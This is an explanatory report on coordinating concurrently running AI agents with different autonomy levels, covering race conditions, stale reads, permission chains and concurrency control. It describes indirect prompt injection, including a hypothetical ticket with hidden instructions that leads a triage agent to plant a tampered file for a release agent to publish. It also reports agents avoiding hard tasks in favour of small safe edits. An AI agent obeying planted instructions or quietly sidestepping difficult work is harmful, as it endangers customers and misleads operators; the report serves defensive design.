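# Running AI systems with different levels of autonomy side by side: conflicts, shared permissions, security risks and isolation

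## What does it mean to run AI systems of different autonomy side by side?

Many organisations now run several AI systems at once, and those systems differ in how much they do before a person looks at the result. A coding assistant may wait for a developer to accept each change. An AI agent in the support department may start whenever an email arrives and work unsupervised until it has finished. An *autonomy pattern* is a standard way of dividing work between a person and an AI system. A *mixed deployment* is two or more systems with different autonomy patterns running at the same time on the same files, accounts or networks. The systems can affect one another in ways that nobody designed, and an organisation that tests each of them alone is likely to miss these effects.

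Ordinary commercial AI agents already differ in autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public material and correspondence with the developers. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing a file. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, gives the user no easy way to step in before it finishes. On six business workflow platforms, a person sets up the agent, and a new email or database change can then trigger it with no human involvement in the task itself. The index doesn't report how many organisations combine these agents, because it surveys products.

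### Basic terms

An *AI agent* is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in an environment such as a computer or a website. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as working in a loop of up to eight stages: the agent takes in a request, retrieves information, reasons, plans, selects an action, executes it, observes the result and reviews its own output. Simple agents skip some stages. Others repeat selection, execution and observation many times within a single plan, so an agent can read a file long before it acts on the contents.

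A *tool call* is a single request for action that the model writes inside that loop, such as a request to open a file, run a command or query another service. Conventional software around the model carries out the request and returns the result.

Whether the call succeeds depends on *permissions*, the rules an operating system or online service uses to limit what an account may read, change or start. An agent works through an account and can do whatever that account can. *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, the US Department of War's guide for military software teams, recommends handling an agent's access like that of a service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person), by granting the least access it needs, stating that access explicitly and reviewing it regularly.

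Permissions determine what a system can do at all, while approval steps determine whether someone has to agree first. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, similarly distinguish agency, which grows with the tools an agent can use, from autonomy, the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement. An agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has little agency and much autonomy. The reverse is true of an agent that has many tools but stops to ask for feedback. A company can change either without changing the other, and it is easy to mistake a limit on one for a limit on both.

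A *sandbox* is an enforced boundary that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or isolation in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) for 9 of the 30 agents they examined. Some of the other developers may well use these measures without documenting them publicly.

*Indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which someone hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the system then follows them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the system, only a way to get it to read the text. According to Staufer and colleagues, security researchers reported in 2025 that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) argue that anything that extends an agent's abilities, whether memory, tools or access to outside documents,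 also gives an attacker another way in.

### Two classifications of autonomy

Feng and colleagues classify agents by the role left to the user. To show the differences, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same. The request is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

A user acting as an *operator* plans and drives the research, while the agent suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. A *collaborator* edits the agent's draft plan, keeps some tasks, hands over others and can take over the agent's work at any point. With a *consultant*, the agent plans and does most of the work, and asks which parts of the literature deserve a closer look. The consultant can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but can't take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or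 about to do something consequential, for instance when it needs a password or approval of the report format it has picked. An *observer* receives the finished report and can read the activity log, but has no control beyond an emergency off-switch.

The "user" in this scheme is whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. So an agent can work under an approver without a person having reviewed anything.

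The other classification, from the US Department of War's *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, sorts whole software development workflows into four patterns.

| Pattern | What starts the work | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive tools | A person, every time | Completes code, drafts comments, explains warnings | Check all output |
| Delegated agents | A person, once per task | Carries out a bounded workflow, such as updating a software component, running the tests and proposing the change | Review and approve the result |
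| Orchestrated systems | Often an event, such as a changed requirement | Several specialised agents work under a coordinating layer | Set policy, watch dashboards, handle exceptions |
| Adaptive ecosystems | The system's own monitoring data | Builds, deploys and improves software continuously | Set direction and limits |

The department calls the adaptive ecosystem aspirational and says nobody yet runs one at operational scale. That judgement dates from when OpenAI's o1 was still a current model, so it may need revising.

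Tasks within a workflow can differ greatly in risk, so the department's governance guide adds an autonomy scale for individual tasks. At level 0, the AI only gives advice. At levels 1 and 2, it drafts material or proposes changes for a person to apply. At level 3, it may execute commands inside a constrained environment such as a sandbox. At level 4, it may submit a change to the shared code but not merge it. At level 5, it merges and deploys changes on its own, which the department does not recommend for most environments. A developer can use level 0 for a delicate rewrite and level 2 for routine tests in the same session. The scale is provisional, and a working group is reviewing whether to restructure it.

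The two classifications do not fully match. For example, if an incoming email triggers an agent that then works alone, its user is an observer in Feng and colleagues' terms. The same agent is hard to place in the department's terms, because a delegated agent starts on a person's instruction and an orchestrated system has several agents with something to coordinate them. Staufer and colleagues found this kind of agent on business platforms.

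### Why the patterns end up mixed

Feng and colleagues argue that a system's autonomy need not follow from its capability, so an organisation need not give all its systems more autonomy as models improve. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, and they can let a weak one run alone on a simple, well-defined job. Shahriar and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as the authority that designers give a system, so a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model and differ only in whether a human approves an action before it executes.

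In some products, the level of autonomy is a setting. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user before each sensitive step, or it can run in an "auto mode" in which an automated classifier checks the tool calls instead. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, while enterprise customers still had to opt in. The mode can also change during a session. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

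Autonomy is not completely separate from capability, though. Feng and colleagues grant that capability can influence autonomy, and their proposed test for measuring autonomy makes the two harder to distinguish. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then increases user involvement until the agent passes a chosen threshold. The least involvement needed to pass determines the agent's autonomy level. A better model in the same design would presumably need less help and so be rated more autonomous. The argument for separating the two is strongest as a claim about what developers and customers are free to choose.

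Feng and colleagues argue for mixing autonomy levels by considering the two extremes. If every agent needs an operator, they all wait for someone to assign them tasks. Agents that only have observers may communicate very little, and people will find a system made up entirely of them hard to steer, debug and audit. The paper concludes that a mix of levels is more likely to be useful, though it says the same of many collaborative agents working together. The Department of War reaches a similar view by considering risk. Code that checks passwords calls for close human control, while a delegated agent is acceptable for test generation, and a mature team may sensibly run both at once. Both arguments rest on plausibility, and neither source offers an experiment that compares mixed systems with uniform ones.

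Both also describe the mixture as something somebody chooses. Anthropic's usage data suggest that it often accumulates without a plan, since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Two developers using the same product and model can therefore run different autonomy patterns on one codebase without knowing it. The Department of War lists conflicts between patterns among its warning signs, but in the companion volume, the *AI Autonomy Implementation Guide*, the part on managing interactions between patterns is still marked "Coming Soon".

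### The example company

Consider an invented software firm, the example company, with three AI systems.

The *editing assistant* changes source code, and only when a developer approves each edit.

The *triage agent* reads support tickets, which any member of the public can file, and labels them by topic and urgency on its own. To judge a bug report, it sometimes builds the version of the program that the customer has. It does this by running as a job on the company's build service, which turns source code into a finished program. Every job on the service can write to the *build cache*, which stores files for later builds to reuse, so the triage agent has write access even though it only needs read access.

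The *release agent* takes the source code, reuses any suitable files it finds in the cache, and publishes the finished program to customers without approval. It holds a release back only while a ticket labelled "urgent" is open. It operates at level 5 on the Department of War's task scale. For production deployment, the department would go no higher than level 4 and would prefer to have a human drive the process.

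Nobody at the company planned these three as one system. They nevertheless have a good deal in common.

| Shared resource | Editing assistant | Triage agent | Release agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Changes it, one approved edit at a time | Reads it | Reads it |
| Build cache | Reads it when running tests | Reads and writes it | Reads it |
| Support tickets | Reads one when a developer asks for a fix | Reads and labels them | Reads the labels |
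| Developers' time | Needs it for every edit | Needs it only when a label looks wrong | Needs it only when a release fails |

### Three kinds of interference

*Interference* is any unplanned effect of one system on another's behaviour or results. At the example company, the triage agent can cause interference in three ways by writing a single file to the build cache.

Suppose the triage agent builds an old version of the program to check a complaint and leaves behind an outdated component under a name the release agent also looks for. The next release then includes the wrong component. This is an *accidental conflict*. There is no attacker, and each system has kept to its permissions and done its job properly.

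*Mixed permissions* are part of the arrangement even before anything goes wrong. The triage agent has no permission to publish software, but the release agent does, and it uses what the triage agent leaves in the cache. So the triage agent's *effective authority*, meaning everything it can bring about directly or by causing other systems to act, extends to the program that customers install. No administrator granted that authority, and a list of the triage agent's own permissions would not show it. In computer security, "confused deputy" is an old term for a system with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to act on their behalf.

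An *attack that spreads* uses such a path. A stranger files a ticket containing hidden instructions. The triage agent follows them and places a tampered file in the cache, and the release agent publishes it. The stranger had access only to the ticket form. Shahriar and colleagues call the channel through which an attacker reaches an agent the entry point, which here is the form.

In a blog post about Claude Code's auto mode, Simon Willison names two safety problems with agents: they may do damage by accident, and someone may hide instructions in what they read. That division works well for a single agent. With several agents, the permissions between them need separate attention, because both accidents and attacks can spread from one agent to another through access that no one meant to grant.

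The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one kind can leave the others untouched. If the company made the triage agent and the release agent take turns with the cache, the tampered file would still go out. Screening tickets for hidden instructions would not fix the outdated component. Removing the triage agent's write access to the cache would block this route to both problems, but the two agents could still conflict over a label. For example, the release agent might check for urgent tickets, find none and begin to build, and five minutes later the triage agent might mark one urgent. Meanwhile, the developer who works with the editing assistant approves every edit, but neither the cache file nor the label ever comes up for approval.

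## How do systems that each do their own job correctly produce a wrong result together?

Telephone companies met this problem long before AI agents existed. Starting in the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let them add optional features, such as call forwarding, to the same basic service. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) defines a *feature interaction* as any way in which one feature modifies or influences another in determining what the whole system does.

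*Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) describes two phone features that each work correctly alone but conflict when used together. Alice has call screening, which stops her phone from reaching certain numbers, including Carol's. Bob's phone forwards calls to Carol when he is busy. If Alice calls Bob while he is on another call, the exchange must either connect her to Carol, which defeats her screening, or not forward the call, which defeats Bob's forwarding. Neither feature has a bug to fix, so somebody has to decide which one takes priority.

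Engineers usually developed and tested features in isolation, according to Calder and colleagues. One formal approach they review defines an interaction as a case where each feature meets its own requirements when it runs alone on the basic service, but the combination doesn't meet all of them. This definition also suits AI systems. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because three systems form 3 pairs and thirty form 435, not counting groups of three or the order of events. It is also hard to tell a computer what to look for. Zave points out that some interactions are helpful, and that the boundary between good and bad is often subjective.

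Telephone features follow fixed rules, so engineers can work out in advance what each one will do, but an AI agent chooses what to read and change as it runs.

### Two agents on one cluster

*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure of this kind on a live system run by Kubernetes, software that manages programs across a group of computers (a *cluster*). For each program, Kubernetes keeps a *deployment*, a specification that includes which *image* (packaged copy of the software) to run.

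The repair agent had a task from AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research test suite built around faults in live services. A bad update had left an unknown number of services on the wrong image, and the agent had to find and repair them all. Three services were affected, including one called geo. The other agent had to prepare a *canary release* of geo, a test copy that receives a small share of real traffic. Its instructions were to check which image geo was using and create a deployment called geo-canary with the same image.

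| Time | Event | Repair agent's information | Canary agent's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The bad update is in place | None yet | None yet |
| Before 4.5 s | Repair agent lists the deployments | Three need repair | None yet |
| 4.5 s | Canary agent reads geo's image | Three need repair | geo uses the bad image |
| 6.1 s | Canary agent creates geo-canary with that image | Three need repair (now wrong: there are four) | geo uses the bad image |
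| 8.2 s | Repair agent restores the good image on its three services | Three repaired | geo uses the bad image (now wrong) |

Both agents reported success, but geo-canary was still on the bad image. It had no running copies yet, so it triggered no alarm. The fault would have appeared only when geo-canary started receiving customer traffic in the next release window.

If the agents had run one after the other, geo-canary would have ended up with the good image in either order. If the repair agent had gone first, the canary agent would have copied the repaired image. If the canary agent had gone first, the repair agent would have found four faulty deployments and fixed them all. Database researchers call a concurrent run *serializable* if it ends as though the participants had run one after another in some order, which this run did not.

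The timing of the reads explains why. The canary agent read geo's image before the repair, so it would have to go first in any equivalent sequence. But the repair agent listed the deployments before geo-canary existed, so the repair agent would have to go first too. Either out-of-date reading would have been harmless without the other. For example, if the repair agent had listed the deployments at seven seconds, it would have found geo-canary and repaired it.

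Giving each agent its own things to change doesn't always prevent a wrong result. Lyu and colleagues cite Claude Code's agent teams as an example of this precaution, since the prompts there tell agents to keep to separate sets of files. The two Kubernetes agents were already separated in this way. The repair agent changed only existing deployments and the canary agent only created a new one, so neither overwrote the other's work. The problem came from what they read, which this precaution doesn't restrict. An administrator couldn't simply divide what the agents read as well, because the canary agent has to read geo's image to copy it.

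The case shows that the failure can happen, but gives little evidence of how often. AIOpsLab's tasks don't compete with one another, so Lyu and colleagues wrote the canary task themselves so that it would collide with the repair. They also report the timing inconsistently: the repair of geo comes at 8.2 seconds in the trace but at 15.7 seconds in a replay, although they call the first 15 seconds identical. This doesn't affect their argument, which depends only on the order of events, and that order is the same both times.

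Lyu and colleagues go further and claim that no stronger model would have acted differently. That seems too strong. The repair agent's closing check listed geo-canary, but the agent dismissed it as outside the incident. A more careful model, or the same model with a more broadly worded task, might have caught the bad image at that point. The canary agent had no similar chance to catch it, because its task gave it no reason to read geo's image again.

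### Stale reads and lost updates

The canary agent relied on a *stale read*, a value that an agent read earlier and still uses after another system has changed it. AI agents are prone to this because everything an agent reads stays unchanged in its context, the running record from which the model works. If another system changes a value from v0 to v1 after the agent reads it, the agent continues to work from v0 until it reads the value again or the surrounding software notifies it of the change. Lyu and colleagues use notification in their coordination protocol.

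A *lost update* requires two writers. Suppose two agents maintain a shared list of known bugs, and both read version 3, which contains bugs A and B. The first agent adds bug C and saves version 4. The second adds bug D to the copy it read earlier and saves version 5, which contains A, B and D but not C, and no error message appears.

Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, gives this pattern a formal definition under the name *structural race condition*. A *shard* is one named piece of shared state, such as the bug list, and a history *H* is the sequence of reads and writes on it. *H* contains a structural race condition on shard *s* if and only if two agents αᵢ and αⱼ:

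- both read *s* at the same version *v*;
- generate changes δᵢ and δⱼ; and
- both commit (save) their changes with *v* as the expected version, without a re-read after the first commit.

In the bug list, *v* is 3 and the two changes are "add C" and "add D".

A program can use this definition to find races in a log without understanding what the agents wrote. Khan's earlier definition was based on outcome and required that the shared state end up outside any valid path to the goal. Khan dropped it after reviewers called it circular. The structural definition isn't circular, but it can't separate harmful races from harmless ones. For example, it would count two agents saving the same spelling correction as a race.

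The definition also leaves out stale reads that affect a different item, although Khan counts these as structural race conditions in the paper's abstract. In Khan's example, four agents work on a software bug. One agent reads version 3 of a database description, which specifies PostgreSQL as the database system. Another saves version 4, which switches to SQLite. The first agent then writes a script for PostgreSQL and saves it as a separate item. The script is for the wrong database, but the definition isn't met because only one agent changed the description. The Kubernetes failure falls outside the definition for the same reason. A team that searched its logs only for overwritten versions would miss both failures.

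Khan's measurements suggest that stale reads can be very common and still do little damage. In one experiment, agents planned data-processing systems with no check on whether their information was current, and 590 of 639 commits came from an agent whose view had diverged from the shared state. In another (n = 600), each agent wrote only to its own shard, and an AI judge rated the results coherent every time, with fresh or stale information. No human validated that particular rating scheme, so the perfect score deserves some caution. Still, a count of stale reads would probably greatly overstate the number of wrong results. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, an agent that has already read a log file usually loses nothing when another agent adds a line to it.

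Updates can also be lost when several agents write to the same item. Khan had four agents write to one shared item under a rule that the last write wins, and silent overwrites occurred in all 20 trials. The setup made overwrites almost certain, but many ordinary shared files follow the same rule.

### Conflicts over an outcome

Two systems that affect the same outcome can also conflict, even if both have current information and they never write to the same item. Research on mobile phone networks has a useful classification of these conflicts. In an *open radio access network* (O-RAN), the equipment that connects phones to the network uses standard interfaces, so an operator can install control applications from several vendors. Each of these applications, called *xApps*, adjusts the network towards a particular goal. They are much narrower than AI agents built on language models, but they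 too are independently developed controllers acting on one live system.

The O-RAN specifications distinguish direct, indirect and implicit conflicts. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) gives an example of each and proposes ways to detect them.

| Conflict | What the xApps do | Example | When software could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
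| Direct | Make contradictory changes to the same setting | One assigns a phone to a cell, and another immediately assigns it to a different cell | Before the change takes effect, by comparing it with other recent changes |
| Indirect | Change different settings that influence the same part of the network's operation | One tilts an antenna and another adjusts a cell's signal offset, so both move the boundary at which phones switch cells | Before the change takes effect, if someone has already grouped the settings as related |
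| Implicit | Pursue goals that clash in a way that is hard to observe | One maximises service quality for a group of users, while another minimises switches between cells | After performance has dropped |

In a direct conflict, one xApp overwrites another's setting. The overwritten xApp may then treat the network's later behaviour as the result of its own change and adjust the wrong way next time. In an indirect conflict, the boundary between cells may swing back and forth as each xApp reacts to the other.

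Researchers disagree about how early software can detect indirect conflicts. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (2024) holds that they can be detected only by analysing events afterwards. Adamczyk and Kliks can detect them sooner because they assume that the operator, a standard or earlier monitoring has already identified which settings are related. To do the same, an organisation with several AI agents would need a record of which files, labels and settings affect the same result. Few are likely to have one, since agents can reach far more kinds of things than an xApp. There is less dispute about implicit conflicts, which *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (2025) also ranks as the hardest to detect.

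The example company could easily have an indirect conflict. Its release agent holds back every release while an urgent ticket is open. Suppose the support staff, sensibly, close a ticket only when the customer has received the fix. The triage agent correctly marks a serious bug as urgent, and a developer uses the editing assistant to fix it. The release agent then holds back the release that contains the fix because the ticket is open, and the ticket stays open because the customer doesn't have the fix. Every system has accurate information and follows its rules, but the customer doesn't get the fix until a person notices the problem.

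Someone can break that deadlock with an exception for releases that fix the urgent bug. Other conflicts come from competing goals. Adamczyk and Kliks simulated two xApps on a network of 19 base stations and 380 users. One adjusted the settings for switching users between cells, to reduce dropped connections and needless switches. The other moved traffic away from busy stations. The simulation then gave one xApp priority whenever the two conflicted.

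When the switching xApp had priority, the number of switches fell by over 7%, but the network blocked more calls. When the load-balancing xApp had priority, blocked calls fell by over 7% and average user satisfaction rose by 0.7%, but switches and dropped connections increased. Adamczyk and Kliks prefer the first arrangement because it did less harm to other measures. An operator that cares most about blocked calls might reasonably choose the second. The simulation covered only direct and indirect conflicts, so it did not test their proposed method for implicit ones.

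### What different levels of autonomy add

All of these failures can occur between two systems with the same level of autonomy. Mixing levels mostly changes the timing, in ways that make the failures more likely.

Consider the gap between reading something and acting on it. A database transaction typically takes milliseconds, while an agent may work for hours or even days, as Lyu and colleagues note. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose other systems change a file at random moments, on average λ times an hour. The probability that a value read *t* hours ago is now out of date is

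1 − e^(−λt).

If the file changes once every two hours on average, λ is 0.5. The probability is then below 1% after a minute, about 22% after half an hour and about 86% after four hours. Agents often search an entire code repository before they start. If an agent relies on 20 such files that change independently, the probability that at least one is out of date after half an hour exceeds 99%. These figures are only an illustration, because real changes come in bursts. Most changes won't affect the task, but it is hard for a long-running agent to find out which ones do.

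Systems with different autonomy also tend to run at different speeds. Adamczyk and Kliks (2023), in *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps*, put the control loops of O-RAN's near-real-time controllers at between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. A controller with a one-second loop can act 1,800 times while a slower system spends half an hour on a single decision, and by then the network may have changed so much that the decision no longer applies. O-RAN also has slower controllers that set policy for the faster ones. Adamczyk and Kliks call a clash between these levels a *vertical* conflict, for instance when an xApp acts against a policy from above. At the example company, a developer who pauses over one edit can fall behind in a similar way, because the triage agent relabels tickets by the minute.

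Systems that run at the same speed can still conflict, as another of Zave's telephone examples shows. A feature named Call ASAP waits until two phones are free and then connects them. Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other while Alice is on another call. When her call ends, both copies start at about the same moment and block each other. Both then wait for the same short time and try again, so they can keep failing even though both phones are free between attempts.

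A person can also approve a proposal that has become out of date. Suppose that at 10:00 the editing assistant searches the company's code, finds that nothing uses an old function, and proposes to delete it. The developer leaves the proposal until after lunch. At 11:00 a colleague approves an edit to a different file that calls the function. At 13:00 the proposal looks the same as it did at 10:00. The first developer approves the deletion, and the program no longer builds.

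Both developers reviewed their edits properly. Software that merges changes line by line would not have helped either, because it catches only overlapping text, as Lyu and colleagues point out. A failed build is easy to notice, but if the first edit had changed a default value that the colleague's code relied on, the program might have built without errors and then behaved wrongly.

The developer in this example approved a deletion based on a three-hour-old search, and the screen showed the deletion but not the search. Waiting for approval had also lengthened the time between the search and the deletion. The most closely supervised system in a mixed deployment may therefore act on the oldest information, while unsupervised agents continue to change things around it. Approval can still be a good check on the proposed action, but when the action runs, something also has to check that the facts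 behind it are still true.

### How common are these failures?

Lyu and colleagues cite an audit to show that such failures are widespread. They write that it attributes more than a third of failures to "inter-agent misalignment", including cases in which agents use the same resource unaware of each other. The audit supports the figure but not their description of the failures it counts.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined, with six expert annotators, more than 200 execution records from seven open-source frameworks in which several agents work as a team on tasks such as writing a program. The researchers derived their failure categories from the records instead of starting with a fixed list, then tested whether different people applied them consistently. At first, three annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, where 0 means no more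 agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators revised the definitions over several rounds and reached 0.88.

In the April 2025 version of the paper, inter-agent misalignment accounts for 36.94% of the failures. Problems with the specification of the task or the system account for 41.77%, and poor checking of the results for 21.30%. The misalignment category has six types of failure:

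- restarting a conversation;
- failing to ask for clarification;
- drifting away from the task;
- withholding information;
- ignoring another agent's input; and
- acting in a way that doesn't match one's own reasoning.

None of these categories is specifically about simultaneous use of a shared resource, and the last could occur with a single agent working alone. Some stale reads may be in the records under other headings, but the 36.94% can't be used to estimate how many.

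The audited systems also differ from a mixed deployment because their designers built them as teams with a common task. Systems that different departments install for different purposes may not exchange messages at all. They would then avoid some of the conversational failures in the audit but be more exposed to silent ones like the bad image on geo-canary. The paper's failure rates come from runs on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old models.

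Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models won't be enough to solve the problem, and compare teams of AI agents to organisations of capable people that fail because of how they are structured. Changes to the agents' roles and the system's architecture improved one framework, ChatDev, by 15.6%, but the researchers still considered this insufficient for reliable use. *Global Coherence* (2026), a formal study of teams whose members are each right while the joint result is wrong, offers more direct evidence. The failures it predicted occurred in its experiments. Giving the missing state an owner removed them, but the variations in inference that the researchers tried did not.

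## How can concurrent agents be coordinated, and at what cost?

The simplest way to stop agents from disturbing one another is to run them in turn. Each agent starts from the state the previous one left, so none works from a value that another is still changing. However, agents have to wait for their turns, and in a mixed deployment the wait can be very long. Suppose the example company ran its three systems this way, and the editing assistant's turn included the time a developer takes to approve an edit. If the developer went to lunch before approving one, the triage and release agents would be idle until the developer returned and responded.

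### Turns, separate files and private copies

Besides running agents in turn, Lyu and colleagues describe two arrangements in common use that let agents work at the same time.

| Arrangement | Prevents | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | Stale reads and lost updates, if each agent starts from a fresh reading | Conflicts over an outcome, such as a release and a ticket that wait for each other | Waiting |
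| Separate areas to write in | Lost updates | Stale reads | Somebody must know in advance what each agent will change |
| Private copies, merged later | Exposure to half-finished work; silent overwriting of the same lines | Edits that fit together as text but not in meaning | The merge, and some systems can't be copied |

Assigning agents separate areas is hard when an agent plans as it goes. Separate areas also leave reading unrestricted, which is how the two Kubernetes agents went wrong.

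Programmers usually make private copies with git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. An agent can have a *clone* (a complete copy of the repository) or a *worktree* (a separate folder of working files that still belongs to the original repository). Slides from a UT Austin course on parallel agents treat the two as interchangeable, provided that the agents also have a system that lets only one of them claim each task.

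An agent's private copy starts going out of date as soon as the agent receives it, which causes problems when the changes are merged. Git would not detect the conflict between the deleted function and the colleague's new call to it, for example. An AI reviewer could in principle catch it. Lyu and colleagues argue that such a reviewer usually fails because it has to infer from the merged code why each agent made its changes, though they offer no measurements of this. Automatic merge rules work where order doesn't matter, as with adding names to a list, but they can't enforce a rule that spans several items, such as allowing only one active release. Nobody can usefully copy a running cluster or a live production database, have agents work on the copies and then merge the results.

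Keeping every agent's work can make the result worse. In an experiment from the S-Bus paper, Khan had agents write to a single shared text. An AI judge found contradictions in all of the results when the software preserved every contribution, but in only 85.6% when the last write replaced the others, because overwriting removed some of the contradictory text.

### When does a concurrent run count as correct?

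Suppose two settings, *x* and *y*, both start at 16. Agent A has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B has to set *y* to half of *x*. If A goes first, the result is *x* = 8 and *y* = 4. If B goes first, the result is *x* = 4 and *y* = 8. If both agents read before either writes, both settings end at 8, which neither order produces.

Database researchers detect such runs with a *precedence graph*. Each participant's whole task, called a *transaction*, is a node. Two operations *conflict* if they come from different transactions, they act on the same object, and at least one of them is a write. The graph has an arrow from Tᵢ to Tⱼ whenever an operation of Tᵢ comes before a conflicting operation of Tⱼ. A run is *conflict-serializable* if and only if its precedence graph has no cycle.

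In the example, A read *y* before B changed it, which gives the arrow A → B. B read *x* before A changed it, which gives B → A. Each agent would have to come before the other, so no order fits. Every run that passes the test is serializable, but the test also rejects some runs that would have ended correctly.

The test also passes some runs that a company would regret. In the earlier example, the release began five minutes before the triage agent marked a ticket urgent. The graph has one arrow, from the release agent to the triage agent, and no cycle. The run is therefore equivalent to releasing first and labeling second, which serializability allows. A company that wants labels to come first has to impose that order itself.

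### Why locks and retries cost so much

Two classical methods keep the graph free of cycles. Under *two-phase locking*, a transaction takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it writes, and in the usual form it holds every lock until it finishes. Several transactions can hold shared locks on the same item, but an exclusive lock blocks all other transactions from locking it.

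With the two settings, A takes a shared lock on *y* and B takes one on *x*. A then needs an exclusive lock on *x* and B needs one on *y*, but each agent's shared lock blocks the other. To break this *deadlock*, the software has to pick one agent, undo its work and start it again.

*Optimistic concurrency control* puts each transaction's writes in a private buffer instead of using locks. When the transaction is ready to finish, the software checks whether anything the transaction read has since changed. If nothing has, the writes take effect together. Otherwise the software discards them and the transaction starts over. Here A would finish with *x* = 8, B would fail the check, and on its second attempt B would read 8 and set *y* to 4.

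Both methods suit transactions that take milliseconds, but an agent may hold a lock through minutes of model inference, and a retry repeats all the inference and tool calls. Agents also read many items, each of which must be locked or checked.

In the previous section's illustration of 20 changing files, the chance that none of them has changed after half an hour is e⁻⁵, or under 1%. An agent with a half-hour task would therefore need about 150 attempts on average under optimistic control. Real changes are less evenly spread, but the check rejects an agent's work for any change, however trivial.

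On live systems, optimistic control and locking both have problems that waiting can't solve. Optimistic control needs to buffer an agent's changes, but an agent repairing a cluster has to run its command for real to see whether the repair worked. Locking needs a way to undo one agent's work after a deadlock, and a cluster has no general undo.

Optimistic control also requires a record of what each agent has read. Khan's S-Bus builds this record by logging the agents' web requests, and rejects a commit if anything in the log is out of date. In a comparison of S-Bus with two established databases, Khan found no structural corruption across 427,308 rejected conflicts. However, about 74% of the items that agents referred to in a single step had no matching request in that step's log. A log kept over the whole session captures more, but Khan still puts its coverage of the reads that mattered below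 70%.

An optimistic check works much better than a lock for a system that waits for approval. In the case of the developer who approved a deletion at 13:00 based on a search from 10:00, a lock on the searched code would have stopped colleagues from editing it for three hours. An optimistic check would have let them work, detected at 13:00 that the code had changed, and made the assistant repeat the search, which takes seconds.

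### What happened when developers tried it

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first had agents of equal status coordinate through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, with a lock to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Locks that expire would presumably have solved the forgetting, but even when locking worked properly, twenty agents slowed to the effective throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting.

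Cursor then tried optimistic control, in which agents read freely and a write fails if the state has changed. According to *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, a third-party summary, this made the system less brittle, but the agents avoided difficult tasks, which no agent was responsible for, and kept making small, safe edits. Cursor eventually adopted a hierarchy. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), a note on Cursor's post, describes how planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge agent decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete.

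*Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) reports that the later system ran continuously for a week with thousands of agents and made most of the commits to an experimental web browser. Cursor expected imperfections in the code and did not intend the browser for external use, which is a different standard from the one a company needs for its billing system.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Nicholas Carlini at Anthropic, describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler in about two weeks for just under $20,000. Each agent worked in its own container on its own clone of the repository. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. A claim reserved the task but didn't lock any files, which may be why Carlini doesn't report the queues that Cursor had.

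Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that the agents could usually resolve them. The arrangement worked well while the agents had hundreds of separate failing tests to divide among themselves. It stopped working when they began to compile the Linux kernel, which is one enormous task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so they made no more progress than a single agent would have.

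To fix this, Carlini divided the work differently. GCC, an established compiler, built most of the kernel, and the agents' compiler built a random selection of the remaining files. If the result failed, the fault was in that selection, so different agents could work on different bugs. Some faults appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and these needed a separate search.

In both accounts, the team made more progress by changing how it divided the work than by improving its locks. Neither account includes a controlled comparison, though, and both describe agents that share a goal and are run by one team. An organisation whose departments have installed their agents separately may have nobody who can change how the work is divided among them.

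### CoAgent: notify the agent and let it repair its work

A database has to block or restart a transaction when a change might affect it, because the transaction has no means of checking whether the change matters. AI agents can often make that judgment, and Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, a layer of software between the agents and the systems they work on, to take advantage of this.

Before CoAgent can coordinate agents, every tool needs a declaration of what it reads and writes, and almost every tool that writes also needs a registered undo. A tool with an undo saves whatever the undo will need before it acts, so it can later restore the earlier state on request. For example, it saves a database's contents before deleting the database.

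1. At launch, CoAgent puts the agents in a fixed order. The final result has to match a run in which they worked one after another in that order.
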